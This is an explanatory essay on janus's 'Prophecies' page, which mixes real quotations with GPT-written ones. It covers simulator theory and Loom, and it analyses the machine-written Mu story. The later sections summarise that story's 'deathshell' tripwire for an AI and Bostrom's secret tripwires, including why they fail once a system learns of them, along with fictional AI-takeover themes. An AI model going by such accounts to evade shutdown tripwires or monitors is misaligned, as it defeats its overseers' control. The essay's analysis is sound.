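# The "Prophecies" page on generative.ink: real and machine-written quotations about language and AI

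## What the page is and the ideas behind it

"Prophecies" is a long web page of dated quotations about language, books, minds and machines. It is on generative.ink, the website of janus, a pseudonymous writer and AI researcher who also posts as repligate. Some of the quotations are real, and a language model wrote the others, which appear under the names of living authors, dead authors and people who seem never to have existed.

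The page's only explanation is one opening line, "some quotes are apocryphal". The quotations follow under 32 year headings, from 8 A.D. to 2026, with no commentary and nothing to distinguish the real passages from the invented ones. The copy archived on gwern.net is about 121,000 characters long, roughly the length of a novella. Five headings cover everything before 1900, with one entry each, and the last four (2023 to 2026) contain well over half of the text.

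Most entries give the passage, then a dash and a name, then a longer dash and a title. Social media posts have only a name, and the Popol Vuh, the sacred narrative of the K'iche' Maya, has only a title. When a fictional character is speaking, the credit usually goes to the character, with the author in brackets. The opening lines, for example, are credited to "Janus (Ovid)". Janus is the Roman god of beginnings, who speaks in Ovid's *Fasti*, and the site owner's namesake. Invented entries follow the same conventions. Under 2020, a real passage on language models by the researcher Leo Gao appears near a passage about Kafka credited to the novelist Anthony Burgess. Burgess died in 1993, but nothing in the layout shows that the passage is invented.

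### janus and the circle around the page

*Janus*, an archived profile on the wiki of janus's circle, dates janus's first appearance to 2020, on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. The profile is partly fiction, and is probably better evidence of how the circle likes to present itself than of anyone's career. One of its descriptions of janus is "a two-faced hyperobject interning as a human being", and a decorative box credits janus with founding Conjecture, a start-up that works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022), wrote only that janus worked there.

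A plainer account comes from *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a bound collection of janus's writing, by someone who knew janus. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write respectable paragraphs and poems on almost any subject. janus spent hundreds of hours with it, first through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure app that ran on GPT-3, and later through OpenAI's programming interface. Those hours led to Loom, a tool for writing with language models, and a series of essays, the best known of which is "Simulators" (September 2022). The preface places "Prophecies" among janus's purely artistic works, beside a machine-written chapter of Harry Potter fan fiction. For both, janus supplied the prompts (the text a model is given to continue) and chose among the results.

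"Simulators" also gave rise to research programmes. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide for newcomers, describes one of them, cyborgism, as a way to use the general intelligence of language models while people keep control of the dangerous parts, above all agency. In practice, a person thinks and does research by steering a model closely instead of handing the task to an autonomous system. janus and Nicholas Kees coined the term in a joint post that was mostly Kees's work, according to its preface. In 2023, two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, took up cyborgism. "Prophecies" isn't research in that sense, but it was made in much the same way.

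### Predicting the next word

GPT-3 takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the text is a half-written quotation, "Every book is a", and only three continuations are possible: "mirror" with probability 0.5, "machine" with 0.3 and "door" with 0.2. (These numbers are made up, and a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.) A program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 selects "mirror", one from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "machine", and anything higher selects "door". If the number is 0.62, the quotation becomes "Every book is a machine". The program then feeds this longer text back to the model, gets a new list of probabilities, and draws again.

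The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities along the way:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If "machine" has probability 0.3 and "that" has probability 0.6 after it, the continuation "machine that" has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the first draw had been 0.31, the quotation would have been about mirrors instead.

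A base model is a language model whose only training is this kind of prediction. Developers show it an enormous amount of text and adjust it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. This training doesn't reward truth or helpfulness as such, so the output depends heavily on what sort of document the prompt resembles. In an example the preface takes from janus's experiments, GPT-3 sorts a list of numbers better when the prompt looks like a demonstration of Python's sorting function, because the next line in such a demonstration is nearly always a correctly sorted list. Similarly, a prompt made up of dated quotations about language and machines will tend to lead to another dated quotation with a plausible name underneath.

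janus's essay was an attempt to say what kind of thing such a model is. Older writing on AI safety had worked with a few imagined types, which Alexander lays out in *Janus' Simulators* (2023): agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT is none of these. It can continue a text in which an agent schemes or an oracle answers, and it can equally well continue a weather report. janus's name for it is a simulator. The character, author or process that it is imitating at a given moment is a simulacrum.

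The essay explains the difference with an analogy to physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer is evidence about the student's grasp of the material, not about a fault in those laws. Likewise, a false or foolish statement in generated text is evidence about the simulacrum, and only indirectly about the model. In "Prophecies", the passage about Kafka comes from an imagined Burgess, and the same model could have produced an imagined opponent of Burgess a moment later. The invented entries therefore need not reflect a single set of opinions, however much they echo one another.

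In the essay, janus rejects the idea that GPT is an agent after all, one that merely likes to play roles. An agent that cared about predicting text well should want text to become easier to predict, and should steer its writing in that direction. But during training, GPT only predicts text that already exists. It is never scored on where a passage it wrote led, so training does not encourage such a preference. I think this argument is only about incentives. It makes the hidden role-player an unnecessary assumption but doesn't prove that none could arise.

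janus's term "simulator" can mislead by suggesting that the model replays, step by step, whatever the original writer did. For example, a table might list the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the table needed only one multiplication, but predicting the primes from the product means factoring a large number, which is far harder. The term describes the behaviour of generated text better than the computation inside the network.

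It does explain some odd behaviour, though. In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Alexander describes a Victorian story in which GPT-3 mistakenly has a character take out a cell phone. GPT-3 then has to continue a text that includes the phone. Human authors who put cell phones into Victorian stories are mostly writing about dreams, simulations or time travel, so the characters are likely to start wondering whether their world is real. Ordinary prediction can in this way produce text that looks like self-awareness.

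### Many texts from one prompt

Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt leads to different texts on different runs. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, proposed keeping all of these continuations and extending each in turn. They call the resulting tree a multiverse, after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in its own branch. The tree grows very fast, since three candidates at each step give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different texts after ten steps. The analogy with physics is loose, because a writer can read several branches, go back and pick another, while an observer in the many-worlds picture can't visit the other branches.

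Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two sources of this variety. They call the first interpretational multiplicity. In a story that begins "The oracle answered at once", the oracle could be a priestess or a computer, and different continuations will settle this differently. They call the second dynamic multiplicity. Even once the oracle is known to be a computer, it may tell the truth or lie. They suggest branching where the probability is spread over several tokens, because forcing an alternative where the model gives one token a probability above 99% mostly produces nonsense.

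Loom lets a writer work with such a tree. The user enters a prompt, sets how many continuations to generate and how long they should be, reads them, and chooses which to extend. Reynolds and McDonell tested a similar interface of their own with five users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three of them reported a new sense of creative freedom, but with so few users and no comparison group, the test is weak evidence about whether the method improves anyone's writing. More relevant to "Prophecies", Reynolds and McDonell observed that when generating text was easy and changing it was awkward, users relied almost entirely on the model's output and could still produce coherent and interesting passages just by choosing what to keep.

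Choosing among a model's outputs can amount to a lot of authorship. Each time a person picks one of eight continuations, they add up to three bits of information. After forty such choices, the finished text is one of 8⁴⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible paths, and the person may not have typed a word of it. Alexander acknowledges this when he quotes janus's Harry Potter chapter, in which the characters come close to describing GPT-3. He calls it a "rigged demo" because janus worked through branches for a long time and chose a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts. The same caution applies to treating the invented entries on "Prophecies" as a sample of what a model typically writes.

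### What further training changes

Most people now use language models that were trained further after the prediction stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual early method, people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. According to the preface, this challenged some of janus's older ideas, because developers were now rewarding models for keeping up one stable, helpful personality, and janus's research moved towards the personalities and welfare of chat models. Alexander saw more continuity, arguing that an assistant is still a simulator, which training has fixed on a single character, and that its statements about itself are part of the simulation.

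The simulator account seems sound for base models but incomplete for assistants. It explains where the assistant character comes from, but is much less help in explaining what sustained reward does to the model that plays it. Developers build an assistant by taking a base model, prompting it to play an assistant and then training that character until it becomes the default, and most of the assistant's knowledge still comes from prediction. But the training also changes behaviour that has no obvious connection with the character. When janus asked an early feedback-trained version of GPT-3 for a random number, it gave 63 a probability of 36% and chose it even more often than that, though nobody had trained it to prefer 63. An older version gave varied answers at the same randomness setting. The dispute matters less for "Prophecies", since janus made the page with base models.

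### When the page appeared

The archived copy has no publication date or record of changes, and the date janus first put the page online is unconfirmed. janus began working with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, so the machine-written entries are presumably no older than that. According to the preface, janus added real quotations as the years the page had prophesied went by, which implies that a version with invented entries for those years existed before they arrived.

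The entries fit this. Those under 2023 include an essay by the writer John David Pressman that looks back on the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February of that year, so janus can't have included it in any version from 2022. "Simulators" also shares several quotations with the page, including a forum comment by a user called Aiyen and remarks by Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that the company's LaMDA system was a person. janus was evidently collecting such passages by September 2022, though the overlap doesn't show whether the page or the essay used them first. Later, in *Claude's Dark Spiritual AI Futurism*, a reader gave the entries up to 2022 to Anthropic's model Claude Opus and asked it to continue from 2023.

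A year heading doesn't show when janus added the entries beneath it. Early readers of the page could assume that anything dated in the future was invented. That test has become weaker each year, and since the start of 2026 none of the headings has been in the future.

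## The real quotations and the history they tell

Readers can only verify the entries under the 28 headings for years up to 2022 by looking up the originals. Most of these entries seem to be genuine. Only their dates connect them, but in order they make a kind of argument. According to this argument, words act on the world, and a book keeps part of a mind alive. Machines will learn to handle language, and one that predicts text well enough will have to learn about whatever the text describes. The people recorded in the text might then speak again. Hardly any of the writers quoted held all of these views. The argument comes from which passages janus chose, where they end, and what appears next to them.

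### Words that act and books that live

The opening lines match A. S. Kline's 2004 translation of Ovid's *Fasti* word for word. Ovid asks Janus why Romans exchange good wishes at New Year, and Janus replies that the gods are listening at beginnings, so "words have weight". At the top of this page, the reply sounds like advice to anyone whose writing a machine might read. In the poem, the two go on to discuss figs, honey and gifts of money, and Janus laughs at Ovid for thinking that anyone prefers honey to gold.

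The cuts matter more in the Popol Vuh extract, which the page lists under 1550. In the story, the gods have made four people who can see everything in the sky and on the earth. The gods dislike this and cloud the people's eyes, like breath on a mirror, until they see only what is near. janus's extract stops before the clouding, at the gods' fear that their creatures "will see everything", which looks like a forecast about AI on this page. The extract also leaves out, without marking the gap, three questions about when planting and dawn will come if people don't multiply. Its first two lines don't match the translation used for the rest and probably come from another one.

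The date is about right, since NOVA Online's *Module 4SA Analyzing Mayan Creation Myth* dates the book's compilation to the mid-sixteenth century. The same course material includes a story that would have suited janus's theme. A visitor with a copy of the Popol Vuh asked his hosts whether they would like to hear the words of their fathers, meaning their forefathers of nearly five hundred years earlier.

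In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton grants that church and state should watch books closely and punish the harmful ones. His next sentence begins with "For" because it gives the reason, which is that books "are not absolutely dead things" but are potent and so can be dangerous. He goes on to oppose licensing before publication. The extract includes his claim that books are potent but omits the concession it supports.

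Franklin's mock epitaph compares his body to the cover of an old book and looks forward to a "more perfect Edition". The page dates it to 1782, but *Epitaph*, part of a Library of Congress exhibition, dates it to 1728, when Franklin was 22. Someone probably swapped two digits, though Franklin did copy the verse for friends at various times. The page's wording matches the Mason-Yale manuscript in Friends of Franklin's *Epitaph for a Printer*, except that it omits the line for the dates of birth and death. The wrong year makes a young printer's joke look like a hope he expressed in old age. Franklin had given up the joke by the time he died, and Wolcott's *Ben Franklin and the Ravages of Time* describes his actual tombstone as sober.

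The next entry, under 1836, is the Prussian linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt's claim that language grows over millennia into "an independent force". He had generations of speakers in mind, but placed between Franklin's book that returns from the dead and the following entry's books that long to be read, the quotation seems to describe language growing by itself.

The next entry, from 1919, is a real quotation from W. N. P. Barbellion's journal. It describes a library porter who never realises that "a Book is a Person and not a Thing". The Shakespeare and Company Project's *The Journal of a Disappointed Man* identifies Barbellion as a pseudonym of Bruce Frederick Cummings. The journal's last sentence announces Barbellion's death on 31 December, but Cummings lived into 1919, as With Hidden Noise's *W. N. P. Barbellion, "The Journal of a Disappointed Man"* points out.

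### Machines that handle language

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplies the page's first statement about learned prediction, in 1961. The simplest way to predict a series of measurements is a weighted sum of the recent ones:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = a₁xₜ + a₂xₜ₋₁ + … + aₖxₜ₋ₖ₊₁

Wiener says that a computer can work out such a predictor from data it has already observed and can go far beyond weighted sums. Language models do both. But Wiener was writing about signals in general, and his remark reads as one about words only because of the entries around it.

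The statistician I. J. Good's entry has a much better claim to foresight. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person would probably need a very large artificial neural net and great skill with ordinary language. He expected it to write "fine prose and poetry at high speed". The page dates the paper to 1963, the year of its first draft, while the Virginia Tech record gives 1965 as the year of publication.

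Good thought that such a machine must work with meanings because associating meanings takes far fewer links than associating wordings. If each proposition can be worded in 100 ways and a mind associates N pairs of propositions, storing the associations between wordings would take 100 × 100 × N = 10,000N links, while storing them between meanings would take only N. Similarly, he said, a listener turns a noisy sound into a word and remembers the word. He called this regeneration. The entry quotes the term but leaves out his explanation.

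The extract is close to the original, but it changes "formal logic", which Good contrasted with natural languages, to "formal language". An ellipsis removes his suggestion that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. The extract also omits the sentence just before its final paragraph, in which Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. These two omissions make Good look more accurate than he was. He also expected the machine to learn from reward and punishment, as a child does, whereas a base model learns by predicting text.

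janus also passed over the part that made Good famous. An ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Gizmodo carried an account of that argument as one that discussions of AI rarely leave out. janus presumably wanted Good on language, and a reader who knows only the usual quotation will learn something from this one.

In a 1967 lecture, better known in English as "Cybernetics and Ghosts", Italo Calvino accepts that a machine could run through every permutation of some literary material, but says the poetic effect happens when one permutation strikes a person with an unconscious and a history. That is a fair description of writing with Loom, where the model supplies the permutations and a person keeps the branch that strikes them.

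The quotations from the 1980s come mostly from fiction and theory. Golem XIV, the supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's book of that name, says that it is an Intelligence and not an intelligent person, as water differs from any particular river or sea. This is very close to janus's distinction between a simulator and its simulacra. Wintermute, an AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), says that it improvises where people plan. Beside this, the page quotes the hacker Case on the novel's other AI, which keeps recorded personalities going as if they were alive. Jean Baudrillard describes copies produced from models with no original behind them. He meant this as a diagnosis of a culture that had lost hold of the real, but on this page it could be read as a technical description.

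Nick Land's entry loses the most by being cut short. The extract, from *Machinic Desire* (1993), describes an AI that no laboratory builds and that draws people towards it from the future. It ends before the essay moves through Freud to economics and describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* summarises Land's belief as "capitalism is AI". For Land, then, markets have the role that language has in the rest of the page.

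### From predicting text to general intelligence

In George Dyson's entry, listed under 2012, an engineer tells him that "we are scanning" all the world's books "to be read by an AI". The entries after it are much more specific.

In a list dated 2016, Alok Singh recommends training one network on everything, adding more data without much cleaning, and combining text with other kinds of data. He proposes "cloze deletion", or filling in blanks, as the default task. (GPT models are trained on a slightly different task, predicting what comes next.) If the network picks up language, Singh writes, "we could just try talking to it". No other entry comes as close to what developers later did. The list is impressive if it was written in 2016, but that date is unconfirmed, and it would have been fairly ordinary in 2020.

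Some of the entries for 2019 respond to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Gurkenglas, a user of the forum LessWrong, thought that a later version might become superintelligent without being a utility maximizer, an agent that pushes some quantity as high as it can. Scott Alexander argued more generally that getting good at predicting language is "a blank check", because almost any fact about the world helps predict some sentence. In 2020 Leo Gao concluded that developers might build an early general intelligence around a language model's internal model of the world.

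This is plausible because knowledge of the world lowers the training penalty whenever it improves a prediction. For each token, the penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. After "She left the ice in the sun, and an hour later it had", a model that has learned nothing about ice might give "melted" a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of about 6.6 bits. A model that has learned what the sun does to ice might give it 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit.

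This shows that a model has an incentive to learn about the world, but not how much a given model learns. A model may instead rely on a shortcut, such as how often "ice" and "melted" occur together. The text may also leave out what everyone already knows. Alexander and Gao were betting that shortcuts run out as models and data grow, so that only something like understanding can reduce the penalty further.

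### Characters in the model and the return of the dead

Google's LaMDA appears in three entries for 2022. In one, Blake Lemoine recalls the most sophisticated conversation of his life. In another, he calls LaMDA "a system for generating chatbots" and says that some of these personas are hardly brighter than an animated paperclip, while others know about a core intelligence and can speak for it. His description of LaMDA as a generator of personas fits the simulator account well. The personas' talk of a core intelligence has a simpler explanation. Lemoine mentions that reaching the deeper personas takes practice, which may just mean learning which prompts lead the model to write a character who talks about its deeper self.

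The third entry is credited to "LaMDA (purportedly)", but its origin is unconfirmed. janus's source was a user of the message board 4chan who claimed to have served briefly as LaMDA's attorney, a claim that builds on Lemoine's public story that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer. The *'GPT-3 fiction' directory* on Gwern's website lists a page whose title is a line from this text, which is some evidence that the text came from GPT-3. But the listing has no author or explanation, and the directory also covers work with other models.

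The passage describes generated text rather well, whoever or whatever wrote it. Its "law of lies" is that the lie comes first, and then the worlds to accommodate it. GPT-3 did much the same with the cell phone in the Victorian story. A false credit on this page similarly leads the reader to imagine the book the quotation came from.

In his entries for the same year, John David Pressman returns to Milton and Franklin. He predicts that language models will be able to rebuild obscure people from fragments of their writing by treating each person as an instance of a type. He calls this Fedorovist, after Nikolai Fedorov, the Russian philosopher who thought humanity's common task was to raise the dead. In an earlier entry, Gwern Branwen asks whether diaries could help restore a person, and recalls his horror at a GPT-2 model trained on chat logs to imitate him.

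Pressman's mechanism has a weakness that the entry doesn't address. If a thousand people could have written the surviving fragment, we can't tell from it which of them did. The model fills the gaps with whatever is typical of similar people, so the result may be convincing without being accurate. The mechanism would work better for someone who left millions of words than for someone who left three letters, yet Pressman most hopes to recover people who have been forgotten.

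### The doubtful entries

Two entries in this range are almost certainly invented. One is the posthumous Burgess passage about Kafka, given the title *The Masks of the Prophet*. The other, credited to Anne Fadiman under 2021, is cleverer because it cites a book she did write, *Ex Libris*. That book is a 1998 collection of personal essays about living with books, while the entry is a mock creation story in which "the text trumped flesh".

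Lawrence Person is a real science fiction writer, but "Twittermind", his supposed story about a fictional Mark Zuckerberg, is unconfirmed. The 2018 entry by Bjarki Brag and the 2022 entries by Doug Cohen and b3rn3d3tt3 are also unconfirmed.

Style is a poor guide to which quotations are real. An entry near the Fadiman one comes from Meghan O'Gieblyn's real essay "Babel", which describes a machine's voice as "an uncanny chorus of intertextuality". Plenty of readers would pick that as the fake. The order of the entries also makes the invented quotations more believable, since a reader meets about two dozen mostly well-known authors before the first doubtful name.

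### How hindsight makes a line of foresight

Suppose someone reads 5,000 striking remarks about language and machines, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of resembling something that later happened. (Both numbers are made up.) About 25 will look prophetic even if no author had any foresight, and the page has roughly that many entries before 2018. Sorting them by date makes them look like steps in a tradition, whether or not the later authors had read the earlier ones. The date headings also get closer together. The first gap is 1,542 years, and from 2018 there is a heading for every year. This reflects real growth in the subject and surely also what janus was reading.

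A fair test of foresight would also count failed predictions and define success in advance. By that standard, Ovid predicted nothing, and Good made several specific claims, some right and at least one wrong. Alexander and Gao deserve credit for taking a position while the question was open. The user Aiyen deserves less credit for remarking that by 2021 general intelligence was obviously near. Aiyen was answering a hypothetical question about what it would look like if general intelligence seemed near, and wrote in the voice of someone looking back.

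The history would look different with other quotations. Willison (2025) posted George Orwell's description of the versificator, a machine in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) that composes sentimental songs for the masses, and commented that Orwell "predicts generative AI". It would fit between the page's entries for 1937 and 1955, but the machine that learns language would then first appear as a producer of rubbish for people the state wants to keep quiet. Claude Shannon is a stranger omission, because his work is a more direct ancestor of GPT than anything on the page from before 2016. In 1948 he generated English-like text by choosing each word according to the one before, and he later measured how well people could guess the next letter.

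The page also leaves out the sceptics. It has no headings between 1967 and 1981, so it omits Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which argued that intelligence depends on having a body and a practical grasp of situations. It also omits John Searle's Chinese room (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules for the symbols. The most direct reply to Alexander and Gao is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

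Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help. Language models now handle requests like that easily, which counts against the prediction. It counts less against the claim that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, partly because today's assistants have learned from more than text, and partly because Bender and Koller could say that giving a useful answer isn't the same as understanding.

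## The invented entries and the story of Mu

The entries for 2023 to 2026 take up about seven tenths of the page, or roughly 85,000 characters. Most of these 45 or so entries appear to be machine-written fiction about a near future in which machines produce much of what people read. The longest follow Mu, an AI that begins as a research tool and may be writing history by the end.

### A list of quotations as a prompt

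Suppose a base model's prompt ends with the heading "2024". The earlier entries are in chronological order and their format hardly varies, so the most likely continuation is another passage about language or machines, with a fitting name and title.

In an anthology, the text under a future year, such as "2024", should come from someone writing in that year, for whom its events are ordinary facts. The invented authors therefore seldom predict anything. They report or remember, without the doubt that would normally come with a forecast. One of them looks back on having fooled a futurology forum with a chatbot a few years earlier.

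The order within an entry matters as well. If janus let the model write each entry from top to bottom, the passage came first, and the probability of the whole entry was

P(passage | list) × P(name | list, passage) × P(title | list, passage, name)

In that case the model produced the passage without imitating anyone in particular, then added a name as a guess at who might have written it. This would explain why many of the invented passages sound so little like their supposed authors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 500 well-known names each had a probability of 0.1% when the model chose the name. Any one of them would be unlikely, but the model would still pick a well-known name half the time.

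Each entry the curator keeps becomes part of the prompt for the next. The OpenAI base model code-davinci-002, which probably wrote the Mu entries, could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, or some 32,000 characters of English. The part of the page before 2023 is about 36,000 characters long. By the time it wrote the entries dated 2026, the model may have had only earlier invented entries in its prompt, unless janus pasted older text back in. That could be why Mu comes to dominate the entries, and why the last ones have so little in common with Milton.

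The task also suited a base model. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* points out that it is hard to construct a document that a base model will continue with something useful, such as working code. A list of quotations is easier to continue, because a quotation can be strange and still fit the list.

### What is known about the method

The prompts, rejected branches and edits behind "Prophecies" are unconfirmed. janus's closest account of the method is the introduction to *Language Ex Machina*, an essay about language that code-davinci-002 wrote with janus's help. janus gave the model one heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", followed by the character ">", which marks a quotation in Markdown, so the essay had to open with a quotation. The model wrote some lines of verse and attributed them to William Gibson.

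Most of the later sections open with a quotation too, and several of the credits are wrong. A version of Hegel's famous sentence about the real and the rational is credited to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Another quotation is credited to an "Appendix F" to Richard Feynman's memoirs, but Feynman wrote his Appendix F for the official report on the *Challenger* disaster. The model produced these false credits without being asked to, by filling in a familiar format with names and titles that often occur near one another.

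janus chose among the continuations on Loom and made occasional small changes. The aim was to reach ideas that janus thought coherent but had never seen in print, some of which later went into "Simulators". janus says that text without some kind of sense never got through, partly because it would "adversely affect further generations". At least one reader declined to take that on trust, but the reason is sound, since every sentence that survives shapes the ones after it.

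janus probably made the invented entries in much the same way, with the list of quotations in place of the heading. Pressman, in *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha*, posted a review of his own essay by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which attributes the Mu text to code-davinci-002 with janus as curator. The model was working from Pressman's essay, so the attribution is presumably his. A base model would need only the next heading, without the instruction to write more quotes that the reader in *Claude's Dark Spiritual AI Futurism* gave Claude Opus.

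### Telling invented entries from real ones

Some of the inventions are easy to spot. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra died in 2002 and the anthropologist David Graeber in 2020, yet both have entries under 2025. Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is a real essay about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, published in *Wired* in 2000, but the page uses its title for a story about an automated board meeting. Mark Honigsbaum's *The Pandemic Century* is a real history of epidemics, but here it seems to be about a network of bots. A reader who knows that the page existed before 23 May 2026 can also tell that Jack Smith's diary entry for that date is invented.

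None of these signs is conclusive. Publishers do bring out dead authors' work, writers reuse titles, and janus added real texts over the years. Pressman's essay on why AI theorists hate language models is real, though it could easily be mistaken for an invention. It appears under 2023 as "whyAIHate.md", which looks like a file name. In it he comforts future AI systems, advises them not to resent their critics and promises that they will rise on the third day. janus's extract leaves out a long and fairly sober history of AI research, starting with Leibniz, that would make the mistake less likely.

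Pressman also seems to have borrowed from the page. The full essay includes the Popol Vuh's line about creatures who have become like gods, which janus quotes near the top of the page. Near the end of the essay, Pressman imagines the critics crying "World-spirit, you have won", which resembles the narrator's cry of "Transformer, you have won" in the last Mu entry. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT.) The Mu entry is probably older. If so, a real writer imitated the invented text, and janus then added the imitation to the page, where readers can't tell the two apart by style. Another 2023 entry under Pressman's name, "Containment", is unconfirmed.

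### Three entries about machine writing

In "Final Blog Entry?", the entry under Dijkstra's name, the narrator asks an AI whether to be afraid of it. It answers "yes, definitely" and, asked what there is to fear, "the end". A link leads to a "perhaps apocryphal" blog post about an interview with Elon Musk from slightly in the future. The narrator then realises that the AI is producing this text in the narrator's voice. Nobody has marked the generated parts, because there would be too many marks.

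That is a fair description of "Prophecies" itself. The word "apocryphal" may have come from the notice at the top, if janus left it in the prompt. The narrator's last question is "you won't kill me?", and the reply is "don't worry everyone becomes me". The credit to Dijkstra is ironic, intentionally or not, because he disliked talk of machines as if they were people and thought that asking whether they could think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines could swim.

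Another 2025 entry describes GoofySpeak, a browser plugin from BeyondMeat, which in reality makes vegetarian burgers. The plugin's name is supposedly an acronym, but the initials spell only GOOFYSK. When a viewer turns it on during a soap opera, one character starts explaining the plot's hidden motives to another. GoofySpeak soon starts interrupting programmes to explain its own algorithms, and then to explain its explanations.

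A language model can fall into a milder version of this loop because its output becomes its input. One remark about the text being machine-made raises the probability of another, and a curator who enjoys such remarks will raise it further. This is enough to explain the many entries whose narrators suspect that they are generated. In the review that Pressman posted, Claude Opus 4 reports that it is itself tempted to go "one level more meta". But a model's report about itself is also generated text, and this one followed an essay on that subject.

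The third entry, which is probably machine-written, is attributed to the journalist Dan Sinker and dated 8 December 2025. Its narrator is trying to reproduce an old form called the essay, which few people can now see the point of. The narrator explains that people used to think they were trapped in some terrible injustice and that one bulletproof piece of writing could put it right. The narrator also remembers that "essay" meant effort, which is close to the meaning of the French original, "an attempt". The entry is among the best on the page, and sadder than the apocalyptic ones around it.

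The entry was mostly wrong about December 2025. The essay hadn't become a forgotten form, and writers were using it to express their worries about AI. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* describes a year in which intellectuals wrote about AI more than about anything else, often in personal essays. One of its examples is an article by Hua Hsu on what happens after AI destroys college writing, so the worry in the entry was real enough.

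### Mu and the deathshell

Mu first appears in an entry dated 2025 and attributed to Gwern Branwen. The story is set at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its work on the risks of very capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, "EY" in the story, founded MIRI in 2000. The story places Mu's creation about twenty-five years later, which matches the entry's date. Mu is short for "multiverse optimizer". It is also the name of the Greek letter µ and, in a well-known Zen story, a monk's answer that means roughly "no".

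The researchers give Mu a problem, and Mu searches possible worlds for an idea that would solve it. Mu's goal is to improve humanity's chance of survival. Yudkowsky worries that the search will turn up something dangerous, so he keeps a nanotech weapon called the deathshell. Its trigger goes off if Mu formulates a statement that pushes the probability of certain events above a tiny threshold, ε. Mu must never think about the weapon or the trigger. But a rule against a thought has to describe the thought, and Yudkowsky compares this to telling someone not to think about elephants. His solution is a trigger that expresses the forbidden hypothesis without stating it.

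The problem also exists outside the story. Nick Bostrom, whose name is in the entry's title, discussed "tripwires" in *Superintelligence* (2014). These are tests, possibly secret, that shut a system down if it shows signs of danger. A secret test stops working once the system learns about it. The story has this problem because Mu follows everything that people publish online, and the entry is supposedly a published account of the deathshell.

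In June 2026 a MIRI staff member admires one of Mu's poems, considers destroying Mu before it gets any smarter, and puts off the decision for a month. In the log of 25 July, Mu is writing fairy tales for academic philosophers, though most of its work is for future AIs. It has no central planner. It runs many lines of thought at once, examines the ones that died, and leaves itself a "rewind button" so that later versions can return to earlier ones. Mu is also compared to a bonsai that prunes itself.

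All this closely resembles writing with Loom, where a person goes back up the tree and cuts branches. The model might have picked up signs of selection from its prompt. A simpler explanation is that janus read several versions of Mu and kept the one that resembled what janus was doing. We can't tell from the finished log which explanation is right, because both would produce the same text.

### The argument with Gwern

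The last Mu entry, "In which Gwern Branwen proves that I am a time-traveling AI", has no named author. Its narrator has come to believe that Mu is rewriting the past. The narrator may be Elon Musk, since the narrator claims to have tweeted that "intellectual property is slavery", and Musk tweets the same words in an earlier entry written as a *New York Times* report for 1 August 2026. The narrator also claims to have written many of Yudkowsky's works, and to have put nanobots in Gwern's brain to make him write testimonies about Mu. Two of the earlier Mu entries are under Gwern's name, so this explains the false credits within the story.

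The narrator asks Gwern to find the flaw in the theory. Gwern answers that nobody can test it. Scientists judge a theory by its predictions, and this one would fit whatever happened. The theory also undermines its own evidence, because the narrator appeals to history for proof while claiming that Mu keeps changing history. Gwern concludes that a story "too good to be false" is also too good to be useful.

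He is right, and the standard rule for updating on evidence shows why:

odds after = odds before × P(what we see | Mu) / P(what we see | no Mu)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that Mu could equally well have produced any of 1,000 histories, so the theory gives the one we see a probability of 0.001, while an ordinary account of the world gives it 0.1. Seeing this history then lowers Mu's odds against the ordinary account by a factor of 100, even though the history is consistent with Mu. If a believer replies that Mu was always going to produce exactly this history, the theory fits better, but it has been tailored to the facts, so its odds before looking at them should be correspondingly lower.

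The objection changes nothing in the story. Gwern hands over a sheet of paper with a message that its readers are trapped and looking for an exit. On the back is a string of claims about Mu, most of which begin with its name. Base models often repeat themselves this way in long outputs. The narrator asks how Gwern found the message, and he replies that it was already there, by which point it is unclear whether he was ever outside the theory he was criticising.

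### Merged selves and stories that come true

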